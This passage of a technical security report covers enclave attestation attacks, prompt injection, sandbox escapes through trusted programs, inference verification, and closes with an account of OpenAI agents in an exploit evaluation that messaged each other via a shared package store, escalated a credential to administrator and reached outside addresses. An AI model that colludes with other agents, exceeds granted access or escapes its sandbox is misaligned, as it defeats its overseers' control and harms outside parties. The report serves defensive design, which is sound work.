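All three attacks require someone to open the server and install a device. TEE.fail also requires control of the host's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The equipment is no longer much of a barrier. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives a similarly low cost for WireTap. The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University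 of Birmingham. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device behaves normally while the server starts and redirects memory accesses only later, so start-up checks miss it.

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Intel certifies a key on each server, and both SGX and TDX reports depend on that key. Chuang and colleagues recovered it from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, which means the machine had every current security update. They could then sign a report about any software on any computer. A forged report can contain the expected measurements, the right nonce and the attacker's public key, so it passes every check in the exchange described earlier.

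The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. A GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode, but the processor's report has to establish which virtual machine is using it. For this reason, *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, calls the processor the trust anchor. With a forged processor report, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own. They ran a chatbot interface that passed attestation without any hardware protection.

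This can harm an organisation even if nobody touches its servers. Someone could buy an affected server, extract its key at home and forge a report that describes the example cluster's model server. If that person could also reach the key service over the network, the service would send them the key to the weights.

### Why the encryption gives data away

Good encryption hides whether two messages are the same by mixing in a value that changes each time, but server processors mix in only the memory address. If *K* is the key, *a* the address and *x* the data, the processor stores E(*K*, *a*, *x*), so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this *deterministic encryption*.

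Suppose a program keeps a patient's test result, either positive or negative, at a fixed address. Someone watching the wires can't decrypt the result but can see when it changes. If they learn the result once, they can recognise that value from then on. Programs that create digital signatures handle many values that depend on the secret key and come from a small set, so an observer who recognises enough of them can work out the key. WireTap and TEE.fail both rely on this.

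Battering RAM works because the memory holds no checksum or version number for the encrypted data. The processor therefore accepts an old ciphertext as current. Keysight (2025) attributes both WireTap and Battering RAM to encryption without integrity or freshness protection.

Intel's earlier SGX for desktop computers protected memory better because the extra value changed with every write. But it covered at most 512 MB, and Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB on servers. Providing the old protection at that size is still a research problem.

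### What the manufacturers say

Intel and AMD both responded that they don't promise these products will withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) pointed to a 2021 paper that had already stated this limit, and said it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the newer attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Operators therefore can't rely on a CVE scanner to warn them.

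Schneier on Security objected that physical access is exactly the threat such products are supposed to resist. Who is right depends on why the customer bought the protection. The attacks change little for customers of a guarded data centre, who mainly want to keep out the provider's software and remote staff. But customers who use the hardware to avoid trusting whoever holds the machine lose its main benefit.

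Some newer designs are still meant to stop attacks that their hardware can't. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that combines processor and GPU protection, and its threat model includes an attacker who can physically probe the memory. The test server had Xeon 6 processors, which Intel lists among those that TEE.fail affects.

Intel offers a partial fix in its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which have a mode that adds integrity protection to encrypted memory. This helps against attacks like Battering RAM but wouldn't stop a device that only records. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix in 2026. The main change since the attacks has been new ways to check whose machine produced an attestation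 report.

### Accepting reports only from known machines

A normal attestation report describes a machine's software but not its location or owner. *TEE Anchor* adds a way to check the owner. Every protected processor has a unique identifier, and the organisation signs a certificate containing the identifier of each processor it owns. The verifier first checks the report as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate.

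Checking the machine identifier in an attestation report works even against a forged report. The manufacturer's certificate ties each signing key to the chip it came from, so a report signed with a key stolen from another machine carries the identifier of the machine the key was stolen from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, and checking a list of withdrawn certificates added less than 1 millisecond.

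Intel has proposed something similar for its own processors. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The statement has an expiry date but no built-in way to withdraw it, and Intel's tool sets a lifetime of five years by default. If an organisation sold a server one year after issuing a statement with the default lifetime, the statement would remain valid for another four years, still naming the organisation as owner. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes.

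The example cluster has only a few protected machines, so the key service can keep a list of their identifiers. This stops the attacker with a server at home, but not someone who can open one of the listed servers. Sakurai leaves that threat to the organisation's physical security. A previous owner of a second-hand server may already have extracted its key. Intel processors have a factory reset that replaces the relevant secrets, and the operator should use it before adding such a server to the list.

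### A signing secret that software can extract

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a machine with old firmware can't produce an attestation showing new firmware. Each chip has a root secret *R*. In simplified form, firmware version *v*, from 0 to 255, receives a secret made by applying a hash function 255 − *v* times to *R*, and the chip derives its signing key from that secret. Version 10 can compute version 9's secret by hashing its own once more, but to compute version 11's it would have to reverse the hash, which nobody knows how to do. However, someone who obtains *R* can compute the secret for every version.

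*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that obtains *R* on EPYC Milan, AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP. The attack uses a flaw in the chip's permanent boot code, which AMD had disclosed in 2021, to run the attacker's code on the security processor. It also relies on a second error: the chip prevents software from reading the fuses that store *R* but not from writing to them. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which an intruder might gain through the server's remote-management hardware.

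AMD answered in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. Operators are still exposed, because nobody can change the boot code built into a finished chip and an attacker can reinstall old firmware. The verifier should therefore reject reports from Milan processors. A list of known machines doesn't help, because a remote intruder can extract the secret from a listed one.

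### Genuine software and incomplete checks

Attestation identifies the software a machine is running but doesn't show whether that software is secure. A model server with the vLLM parser flaw from 2025 would have passed every check, and an attacker could still have taken it over through a request. Firmware has the same problem. Shen and Qin list several flaws in genuine AMD firmware and processor microcode that exposed confidential virtual machines. AMD's fixes raise the version number in the report, so a verifier can require the fixed version, but until a fix exists, a vulnerable machine still produces a valid report.

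Some attacks use data that the measurement leaves out. The host gives each virtual machine ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs. Shen and Qin cite an attack in which a malicious host used these tables to insert code into the guest's kernel. AMD's start-up measurement doesn't cover the tables, so no reference value could reveal the change. Shen and Qin suggest dividing the virtual machine into privilege levels so that a compromised guest kernel can't reach everything in it. That reduces the damage, but the most privileged part still has to be free of flaws.

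The verifier may also lack the reference values it needs. Schambach and colleagues used an open-source verifier that had none for some of the NVIDIA H200's measurements, so they skipped those measurements. They also skipped the check of the processor's signed report because their pre-production processors had a different Intel root key. These shortcuts were reasonable in a speed test, but in production they would let an attacker forge the processor's report, or change the unchecked parts of the GPU's firmware, and still pass. A verifier should treat a missing reference value as a failure. If the operator has to allow an exception, the result should name the unchecked measurement.

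### Changes after the check

*C8s* describes how the processor finishes the start-up measurement before the guest's operating system runs. Even a new report therefore can't reveal a later break-in.

Kubernetes keeps starting, moving and stopping programs, so an attestation report on a virtual machine may not cover a program that Kubernetes started in it later. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) identifies the mismatch between these constant changes and hardware attestation as a problem that existing products haven't fully solved.

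*EnclaveX* addresses this by measuring each application as it starts. A module in the guest's kernel computes the application's fingerprint and signs it. In the tests, this took about 15 milliseconds, on top of 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU. The method detects a replaced program, but not an attacker who takes over the approved program while it is running. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel could also make the module sign anything. The operator still needs the nightly restart, the network limits and checks on what the server sends back.

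### A report from the wrong machine

Many systems send the attestation report during the *handshake*, the exchange that sets up an encrypted TLS connection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection and proved all of them insecure using ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. An attacker between the two ends can get a genuine report from one machine and use it to make the client accept a connection to another.

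Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI work, had this weakness. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, its attestation report was tied to a temporary key but not to the encrypted connection, so anyone who obtained the key could relay the report. By September, the vendor Privasys had changed its affected software to perform attestation after the handshake, but Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's AI system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable.

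In the repaired design, the two ends first set up the connection and then include a value derived from its shared secret in the report. An attacker in the middle has two separate connections with different secrets, so a report made for one fails the check on the other. The client has to complete this check before sending anything confidential.

Sakurai argues that, barring bugs in the protected program, a well-built system can leak the temporary key only through a physical attack, so checking the machine's owner would be enough. Sardar and colleagues reply that an attacker might also predict the key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw that made an instruction return poor random numbers while reporting success, and a copied virtual machine may repeat the original's random numbers. Such failures are common enough that relying on Sakurai's assumption seems unwise.

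The key service in the example cluster has a similar weakness. It encrypts the weights' key with the public key in the report, so a relayed report is useless without the matching private key. If that private key leaked or was predictable, the attacker could decrypt the weights' key. Checking the list of known machines wouldn't stop this, because the report came from a listed machine. Creating a new key pair for each release limits the damage from a leak. Sending the weights' key over a connection with attestation after the handshake adds a second barrier.

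### Administrators inside an attested machine

Kubernetes has a standard command that lets an administrator run programs inside a container. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators can use it to enter a confidential virtual machine and work there with full rights. Memory encryption doesn't stop them because programs inside the machine see decrypted data. The attestation report also remains valid because the software that accepts the command is part of the approved image.

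*EnclaveX* addresses this by giving keys to the application instead of the virtual machine. A trusted service in its own TEE releases the keys only after the application passes a separate check. *EnclaveX* also turns off the guest kernel's memory-dumping functions so that an administrator can't use them to copy the keys. This caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine.

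The design should stop an administrator from getting the keys just by asking for them, but it may not stop a determined one. In the tested configuration, the application's memory had no further encryption inside the virtual machine, so only the guest's kernel protected it from an administrator with full rights. The tests measured speed and attestation time, and none had an administrator try to get the keys. The threat model excludes side-channel attacks.

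A model server does the same job every day, so a simpler fix is possible. The operator can build its image without a remote shell or any other program that accepts commands from administrators. A matching measurement then shows that the machine started without such a program. Staff would have to diagnose problems from logs, or on a test machine with no real prompts. But anyone who can approve reference values can still approve an image that includes a shell.

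### When the owner is also the verifier

In the example cluster, one organisation owns the machines, runs the verifier and owns the data. If one administrator controlled everything, attestation would add almost nothing, because that person could approve any measurement. Attestation becomes useful when the organisation splits control among separate people and machines, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't gain control of the others.

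Attestation is most useful against a remote intruder on a GPU host. The intruder can't install an interposer over the network and can't approve their own software if the verifier runs elsewhere. The weights and prompts then stay hidden unless the intruder finds a flaw in the protected software or the processor. The key service needs equally strong protection. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which Sardar and colleagues quote, warns that confidential computing doesn't remove a system's dependence on identity and key management.

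For insiders, the benefit depends on their job.

| What the insider can do | What attestation adds | What else the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Administer GPU hosts remotely | Hides weights and prompts | An image without a remote shell |
| Open the servers | Very little | Locked racks, and two people for every visit |
| Approve reference values or change the key service's policy | Nothing | A second person's approval, and a log that neither can alter |

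Outside users are in the weakest position. Suppose the organisation sells access to its model and promises customers that it can't read their prompts. Customers can check the attestation reports themselves, but the organisation has physical access to the servers, so it could use an interposer to forge them. A certificate of ownership doesn't help because it comes from the same organisation.

A third party must vouch for the machine's location. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), that party is a cloud provider, which certifies a TPM linked to the protected virtual machine. According to Sakurai, each TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. One of its methods is to have members witness machines in person, and a majority must vote for each addition. For most private clusters, it would be easier to put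 the customer-facing service in a provider's data centre, where the organisation's own staff can't open the servers.

Whether attestation is worth using therefore depends on the data and the attacker. If anyone can download the model, only the prompts need hiding. If the same three people administer every machine, they should divide their powers before they buy new hardware. Attestation makes most sense when the weights or prompts are very valuable, many people can administer the hosts remotely, and few can enter the server room. The protection can slow small models considerably. Schambach and colleagues found that it reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's throughput by 35 to 63% on one H200, with the smallest loss when the server handled many requests at once.

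Protected mode would also weaken the separation between the example cluster's teams. On the cluster's H200-type GPUs, it would require all eight GPUs in a server to belong to one virtual machine, so two teams' model servers would share a kernel and a GPU driver. An intruder who took over that kernel could reach 100 sessions instead of at most 60. The planned 15% slowdown would also take up the equivalent of 2.4 of the cluster's 16 GPUs. Unless its weights are secret and very valuable, the organisation should keep the four virtual machines separate and use TPM checks on the GPU hosts, which detect altered start-up software with almost no overhead. It can reconsider when it replaces the GPUs with Blackwell models, if their four-GPU groups work reliably in protected mode by then.

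## Handling and checking what workers send back

A worker inside an intact sandbox can still do harm through its results, because the controller has to read them. The controller needs to check separately that each result is safe to process and that it is true, since an accurate test report can crash the program that reads it, and a well-formed one can list tests as passed that the worker never ran.

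### Making a result safe to read

After a code worker runs the developer's failing test and edits two files, its message to the controller needs only four fields: the number of the command it ran, the exit code, the printed text and the changed files. The controller should reject any message that has missing, repeated or extra fields, or an exit code that isn't a whole number from 0 to 255. It should identify the session from the worker's credential, since a session name in the message could be false.

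*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes checks of this kind in a system whose workers were even less trustworthy. The system trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples generated by volunteers' computers, which anyone could register. Before using a file, it confirmed that the file had the right structure, that the training program could load it, and that every reported score fell within set limits. A fixed formula assigned each worker its questions, so the system could detect a worker that had picked easy ones. A private controller can get a similar benefit by matching each result to a command that is still awaiting one.

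*Size limits* have to apply while the data is arriving, because checking afterwards is too late to protect the controller's memory. If all 200 code workers send data at once, the controller receives 200 MB at 1 MB each, but 200 GB at 1 GB each. Some test logs are legitimately longer than 1 MB, so the controller can keep the beginning and end and discard the middle.

Workers should return results in a format that holds only plain data, which rules out pickle and any other format that can run code when a program loads it. The text workers print can contain control codes that change what a terminal displays, so the controller should remove them before staff read the log.

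*File paths* need careful checking. *Takedown* (2025) examined eight coding agents and found 15 security issues, mainly caused by weak policies, such as allowing file operations outside the workspace. A sound policy can also fail because the check is wrong. Canyon Road's *A Year of AI Tool Exploits* describes a flaw that the security company Cymulate found in Anthropic's file server for AI tools. The server compared only the beginning of a path with the allowed folder's name. Under such a rule, a worker allowed to use `session-1` can also reach `session-12`. Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2025. A correct check follows any links and then compares whole folder names. Linux can also block a path from leading outside a given folder as it opens the file, so a worker can't get out by swapping in a link after the check.

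An *archive*, such as a ZIP file, combines these problems. The worker chooses every file and folder name in it, and some formats can also store links. An archive can expand from, for example, 10 MB to 10 GB when unpacked, much like a compressed request sent to a model server. The unpacking program should create only ordinary files and folders, check each path, and stop when the total unpacked size reaches a limit. It should count the bytes itself, because the sizes listed in the archive may be false.

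Even carefully written parsers have flaws, so the controller should run them in a separate process with no network access or credentials. That process reads one result, writes a short message in a fixed format, and exits. The controller still checks the message, since a hostile result may have compromised the parser. Starting a new process for each result takes little time. If each of the cluster's 1,200 daily sessions runs 200 commands, the controller receives 240,000 results a day. At the 6 milliseconds that Wang and Zheng list for starting a Landlock and seccomp sandbox, the new processes would add 24 minutes of start-up time a day.

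### Files that trusted programs run later

These checks can't make a returned file harmless, because the danger may depend on which program opens it. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven ways around the protections of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent rarely had to break the sandbox itself. It wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or acted on its contents.

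The trusted programs were doing ordinary work. A code editor, for example, looks for the project's Python installation, reads its Git settings and loads its list of tasks. Each of these steps can run a program. The designers of these features assumed that a person had written the project's settings, but now an agent may have just written them.

Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers, but the vendors' responses support its findings. They fixed five of the seven flaws. Google gave the two in Antigravity a lower priority because they were hard to exploit. For instance, a user had to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. That is little reassurance for a cluster meant to work on whatever repositories its users supply.

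Operators should therefore treat any file a worker could have changed as a program written by that worker. Any process that runs the file, loads it as settings or scans it should have no more permissions than the worker had.

| What comes back | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Build scripts and tests | Run them only in a new code worker with no credentials for outside services |
| Configuration files | Have trusted programs read their settings from a place where no worker can write |
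| A Git repository | Take only the changes, as a text patch, and apply them to a clean copy inside a sandbox |

A repository needs this treatment because it contains Git settings as well as the project's files, and some of those settings name programs for Git to run. Even a command that only displays information can cause Git to run them. Cohen and colleagues found that Codex had approved one Git command because its name looked harmless, without checking its arguments or side effects.

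The rule also applies to machines outside the cluster. Many code servers automatically build and test every new branch, sometimes with credentials for publishing software. If the developer's agent uploads its repair to a new branch, that build could run the agent's code before anyone has reviewed it. Builds of these branches should have no access to secrets. The developer may also open the branch in an editor on her laptop, so the review should come first and highlight any changed file that can start a program. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval for those changes and recording whether each file came from a person, the original repository or an agent.

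### When a language model reads the result

In this cluster, an ordinary program enforces the rules, but the model chooses the next command, and the controller adds each result to the model's prompt. A language model cannot reliably separate the text it should obey from the text it should only read. If a test prints a sentence telling the reader to upload the project somewhere, the model may request that upload. This is called *prompt injection*. The message can pass every check on format and size because the harmful part is ordinary language.

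One defence is to filter the text for instructions, using a list of patterns or another model. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hostile results and an attacker makes 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A real attacker would also learn from the failures. The filter also flags some harmless results, because genuine error messages often contain instructions to install or run something. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 240 false alarms a day in the example cluster.

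The other defence is to limit what the controller may do after it reads the result. The controller sets a session's permissions based on the developer's request before any worker replies, and nothing in a result can add to them. A successful injection can then misuse only the permissions the session already had, which in the example are access to one project and permission to upload to one new branch. The controller can also require a person's approval for every outside action once the session has read untrusted text. That is safer, but people who must approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

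A stricter version uses two models. One reads the result but has no tools, and can return only a value from a short list, such as "passed", "failed" or "did not run". The other plans the work and never receives the text of the result. This is enough for checking whether a job finished, but not for debugging, where the planning model needs the error message.

Limits should take priority because they hold even when the model is fooled. One question Cohen and colleagues ask of any agent system is which controls are deterministic and which depend on the model's behaviour. In the example cluster, ordinary code should decide which workers to start or stop, which credentials to issue and which team's data a session may read. A filter is still worth adding because it stops crude attacks and its alarms can reveal that someone is attempting one.

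### Stores that several workers can write to

Workers that share a folder aren't isolated, even if a firewall blocks traffic between them. One worker can write a file and another can read it, much as agents at OpenAI communicated through a message board. The file may carry stolen data, a program or instructions for the second worker's model. File names, sizes and timestamps can also carry data, so blocking hostile content isn't enough.

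Operators often create such stores to save time. A shared build cache keeps compiled code so that the next worker doesn't have to compile it again, and shared notes let an agent reuse what it learned in an earlier session. Either one lets a compromised session affect later sessions, even after the controller has destroyed the compromised worker. If one of the large teams shared a writable cache, one compromised worker could reach the other 59 sessions running at the time and any that used the cache later.

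Giving each session its own place to write, which no other session can read, fixes this. If a result is needed outside its session, the controller checks it and copies it to a store that workers can only read. Sessions can still share a build cache if only a trusted build process fills it, from reviewed source code. Workers with unreviewed changes then have to compile their own files, which loses some of the time the cache was meant to save.

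Jaghouar and colleagues faced a similar choice when they sent new model weights to their volunteer workers. Letting the workers pass pieces of the weights to each other would have used their spare bandwidth. But it would also have exposed their network addresses to other workers, so the project sent all the weights through trusted relay servers.

### What spot checks can catch

A false result can come from an intruder, a fault or, on rented machines, a provider saving money. The simplest way to check a code worker's result is to run the same command on the same files in a new worker. This catches a worker that misreported the outcome, but not a test that the model rewrote to always pass, because that test will pass again.

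Repeating every answer from a model server takes a lot of computing, so most proposals check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the answers is false and the controller checks *k* of them perfectly, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

The formula assumes that *k* is small compared with the total number of answers.

| Share of answers altered | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
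|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

For a given share of false answers, the total number of answers doesn't affect how many the controller must check, so spot checks remain practical in a very large system. But they work only against widespread tampering. If exactly one answer in a million is false, the controller would have to check 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

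Real checks are imperfect, and if each one recognises a false answer with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)ᵏ. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives an example in which a server cheats on 10% of requests and each check recognises a false answer only 1% of the time. About 3,000 checks still give a 95% chance of catching the server. False alarms cause more trouble. With a 1% false alarm rate, 300 checks of a completely honest server have a 95% chance of producing at least one alarm, the same chance that perfect checks would have if 1% of its answers were false.

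The controller must choose the sample after the answers arrive, so that a server can't return correct answers only to the requests that will be checked. It should also sample each server separately. If one of four servers alters 1% of its answers and all four handle equal numbers, only 0.25% of the cluster's answers are false, and 300 checks across the cluster would find a false answer just 53% of the time.

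Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, designs such checks for an adversary who cheats only when detection is unlikely. A provider that saves money by using a smaller model fits that description. An intruder who needs just one harmful command to run may accept the risk of detection, and the check may come after the command has done its damage, so the permission limits have to handle that case.

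### Why two correct runs can differ

The obvious check is to run the model again on a trusted machine and compare the answers. *EigenAI* (2026), a system based on this method, needs honest runs to match bit for bit, because otherwise a mismatch doesn't show whether the server was dishonest. Ordinary model servers don't guarantee identical output.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and the sum is also 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of GPU, the software version and the *batch size*, which is how many requests the server is processing together. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025),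 changes in batch size are the largest source of differences.

A tiny difference matters when two possible tokens have almost equal scores, because one run may pick the first token and another the second, and the answers can then diverge completely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

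An operator can remove the differences by making the server add numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to Cankaya, one such method lowers throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for its own version. *LLM-42* (2026) limits the overhead to requests that need repeatable answers. It generates text normally, verifies it, and rolls back whenever it finds a mismatch.

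Cankaya shows that the operator can instead leave the server unchanged and record the conditions of each run. Repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different GPUs, when the GPU type, weights, software versions, division of work among GPUs and batch sizes were the same. Some models with compressed integer weights were exceptions, because one of their programs added numbers in an unpredictable order. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the operator can record it as one number per step.

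The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU types on an ordinary processor. For the attention part of a small model, it matched all 71 million values compared. But it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type.

### Checking without an exact match

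Other methods tolerate small numerical differences. Most also save time by giving the checker the finished answer, because a model can process existing text all at once, whereas it normally generates text one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues say that processing existing text is often three to five times as fast.

*Activation fingerprints* record a small part of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least. It does this once every 32 tokens and packs the values and their positions into 258 bytes. The checker repeats the calculation and compares the results. It allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, which sets a number's approximate size, and sets further limits on the finer digits. Honest runs had at most 28 exponent differences.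 Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125.

A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest server can write any answer it likes, run the real model over it and return a valid fingerprint. Running the real model would cancel the savings for a provider who wants to avoid doing so, unless the provider writes the text with a small model and uses the large one only to process it. This extra step would hardly hinder an intruder who wants to insert a command. Jaghouar and colleagues, who used TOPLOC in their volunteer network, therefore also checked whether the chosen tokens were likely under the large model.

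*A shared random seed* lets the checker also test which tokens the server chose. Most servers pick a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a checker with the same seed should pick the same token. Suppose the checker's totals are 2.20 for token A, 2.19 for B and −2.80 for C. If the server chose B, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain, but if it chose C, the gap is 5, which rounding probably couldn't explain. Karvonen and colleagues cap extreme gaps, then average over many tokens. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

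The gaps are harder to interpret when the server and checker use different hardware. When both used the same type of GPU, 99.9% of the tokens from one honestly run model had a gap of at most 0.01. When the server used an older type, that limit rose to 4.02. With matching GPUs, the method detected both compressed weights and a slight change in the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choices are. With the older GPU on the server, it detected only the compressed weights.

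The controller has to choose the seed. If the server chose it, it could try many seeds until one produced the desired answer. The method also needs adapting for servers that use speculative decoding.

*Statistical tests* need only the text of the server's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers to the same prompts from the server and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two groups differ more than chance would explain. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services differed from the published model. A difference doesn't prove cheating, because honest providers use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by adjusting to the overall randomness of the answers, then counting those that the claimed model would still be unlikely to produce. It also held two older tests, including the one from *Model Equality Testing*, to the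 same standard for false alarms, and neither detected a server that replaced 10% of its answers.

The results below come from different models and kinds of tampering, so they don't form a ranking. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Measured errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Cankaya) | No differences across repeated runs under fixed conditions, apart from the exceptions above | About as much computing as the original answer |
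| Activation fingerprint (Ong and colleagues) | No false alarms or missed changes in the tests | 8 bytes per token, about 1% of throughput in INTELLECT-2, and one pass over the text |
| Shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, but 3,000 or more for smaller changes | No extra data, and one pass over the text |
| Comparison of two samples (Gao and colleagues) | Missed 23% of altered models in the median case, with a 5% false alarm rate | Ten answers per prompt, and under $1 per audit |
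| Count of surprising answers (*API-TAIL*) | False alarms of at most 6.9%, and at least 69% detection of 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | 200 requests, under $0.16 and up to eight minutes on one GPU |

The perfect score for fingerprints depends on which changes the researchers tried. Ong and colleagues say that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations is small, and that slight changes to a prompt or a model are much harder to detect. Text-only tests have trouble with similar changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that their ability to detect compressed weights depends on the prompt and the model. *API-TAIL* never detected one close relative of the claimed model at the 10% rate in one setting, even with 400 requests. Statistical tests also apply to a whole batch, so the controller can't use them to identify which answer was false.

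Someone without the weights could ask for a cryptographic proof instead. Ong and colleagues estimate that an earlier system would need 23 days to prove one answer of 2,000 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving a random sample of the calculations. A proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a GPU, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. At the default setting, however, the checker can accept an answer even if nearly half the calculation was wrong. Reducing that share to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Attestation also gives evidence of which model ran but, as Song points out, requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. The operator of a private cluster has the weights and can repeat the calculation instead.

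### Choosing checks for the example cluster

A shared seed suits this cluster best because the controller already sends every request and can add a seed, and all the GPUs are the same type. Bandwidth is scarce, and fingerprints at 8 bytes per token would triple the 10 kB a second that a model server needs for 50 sessions. An intruder could hide pieces of the weights in the extra data, cutting the time needed to copy out the 300 GB file from 347 days to 116. A shared seed makes data harder to hide. It leaves the server so little choice of tokens that Karvonen and colleagues suggest using it to detect data hidden in answers.

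The operator can run the checks after each nightly restart, before a team's server accepts new work. For each server, the controller picks 300 of the previous day's answers at random and sends them back to that server with their prompts and seeds. If each has 32,000 tokens and the server processes 10,000 tokens a second, this takes 16 minutes. No team's prompts go to another team's server. But an intruder who controls the GPU host could falsify the check too, so the host should first pass its TPM check.

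These checks are most likely to catch faults that affect many answers, such as the wrong model version or a software error. Karvonen and colleagues mention an error at Anthropic that sometimes prevented the server from choosing the most likely token and went unnoticed for weeks. The checks might also catch cache mix-ups like those GRIEF found, if they happened often enough.

To catch a single false command, the controller would have to check the answer before acting on it. It could limit these checks to outside actions. With one upload per session, that is 1,200 checks a day, or about 64 minutes of work at the same speed. The checks would need a separate trusted machine with four GPUs, which would increase the cluster's current GPU count by a quarter. That machine would process prompts from all four teams, so it would need protection as strong as the controller's. A successful check would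 still show only that the right model produced the command, which may have resulted from an instruction hidden in an earlier result.

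## Testing the boundary and stopping workers

A broken firewall rule can go unnoticed for months because legitimate jobs never use the connection it should block. To find the fault, the operator has to deliberately attempt forbidden actions or notice when someone else does. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July 2026, when its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The two companies' accounts show which assumptions were wrong and how many chances staff had to stop the agents sooner.

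### The design OpenAI intended

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards on its public products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container with tools such as a shell and Python, and controls outside the container limited its network access. The containers had no direct internet connection and installed software through JFrog's package service, Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. Agents on separate tasks were supposed to work alone.

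Artifactory could fetch packages from outside, so the design resembled the example cluster with an on-demand mirror.

### Four assumptions that failed

OpenAI gave the containers a shared credential for Artifactory, expecting them to use it only for packages, but it also let them write files. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board. This required no software flaw, but on 26 June agents exploited one to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential.

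Artifactory, a store that workers could write to, let them get around the separation between containers. OpenAI removed the shared credential when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but agents soon started a new message board by putting messages in directory names, which needed no credential. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note that Artifactory wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart.

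OpenAI also assumed that Artifactory, the service with internet access, would use that access only to download packages. Agents made Artifactory send requests to other addresses on 26 May, and they found new ways to do so after the July rebuild. A reachability graph would have shown this path even if nobody knew about the flaws.
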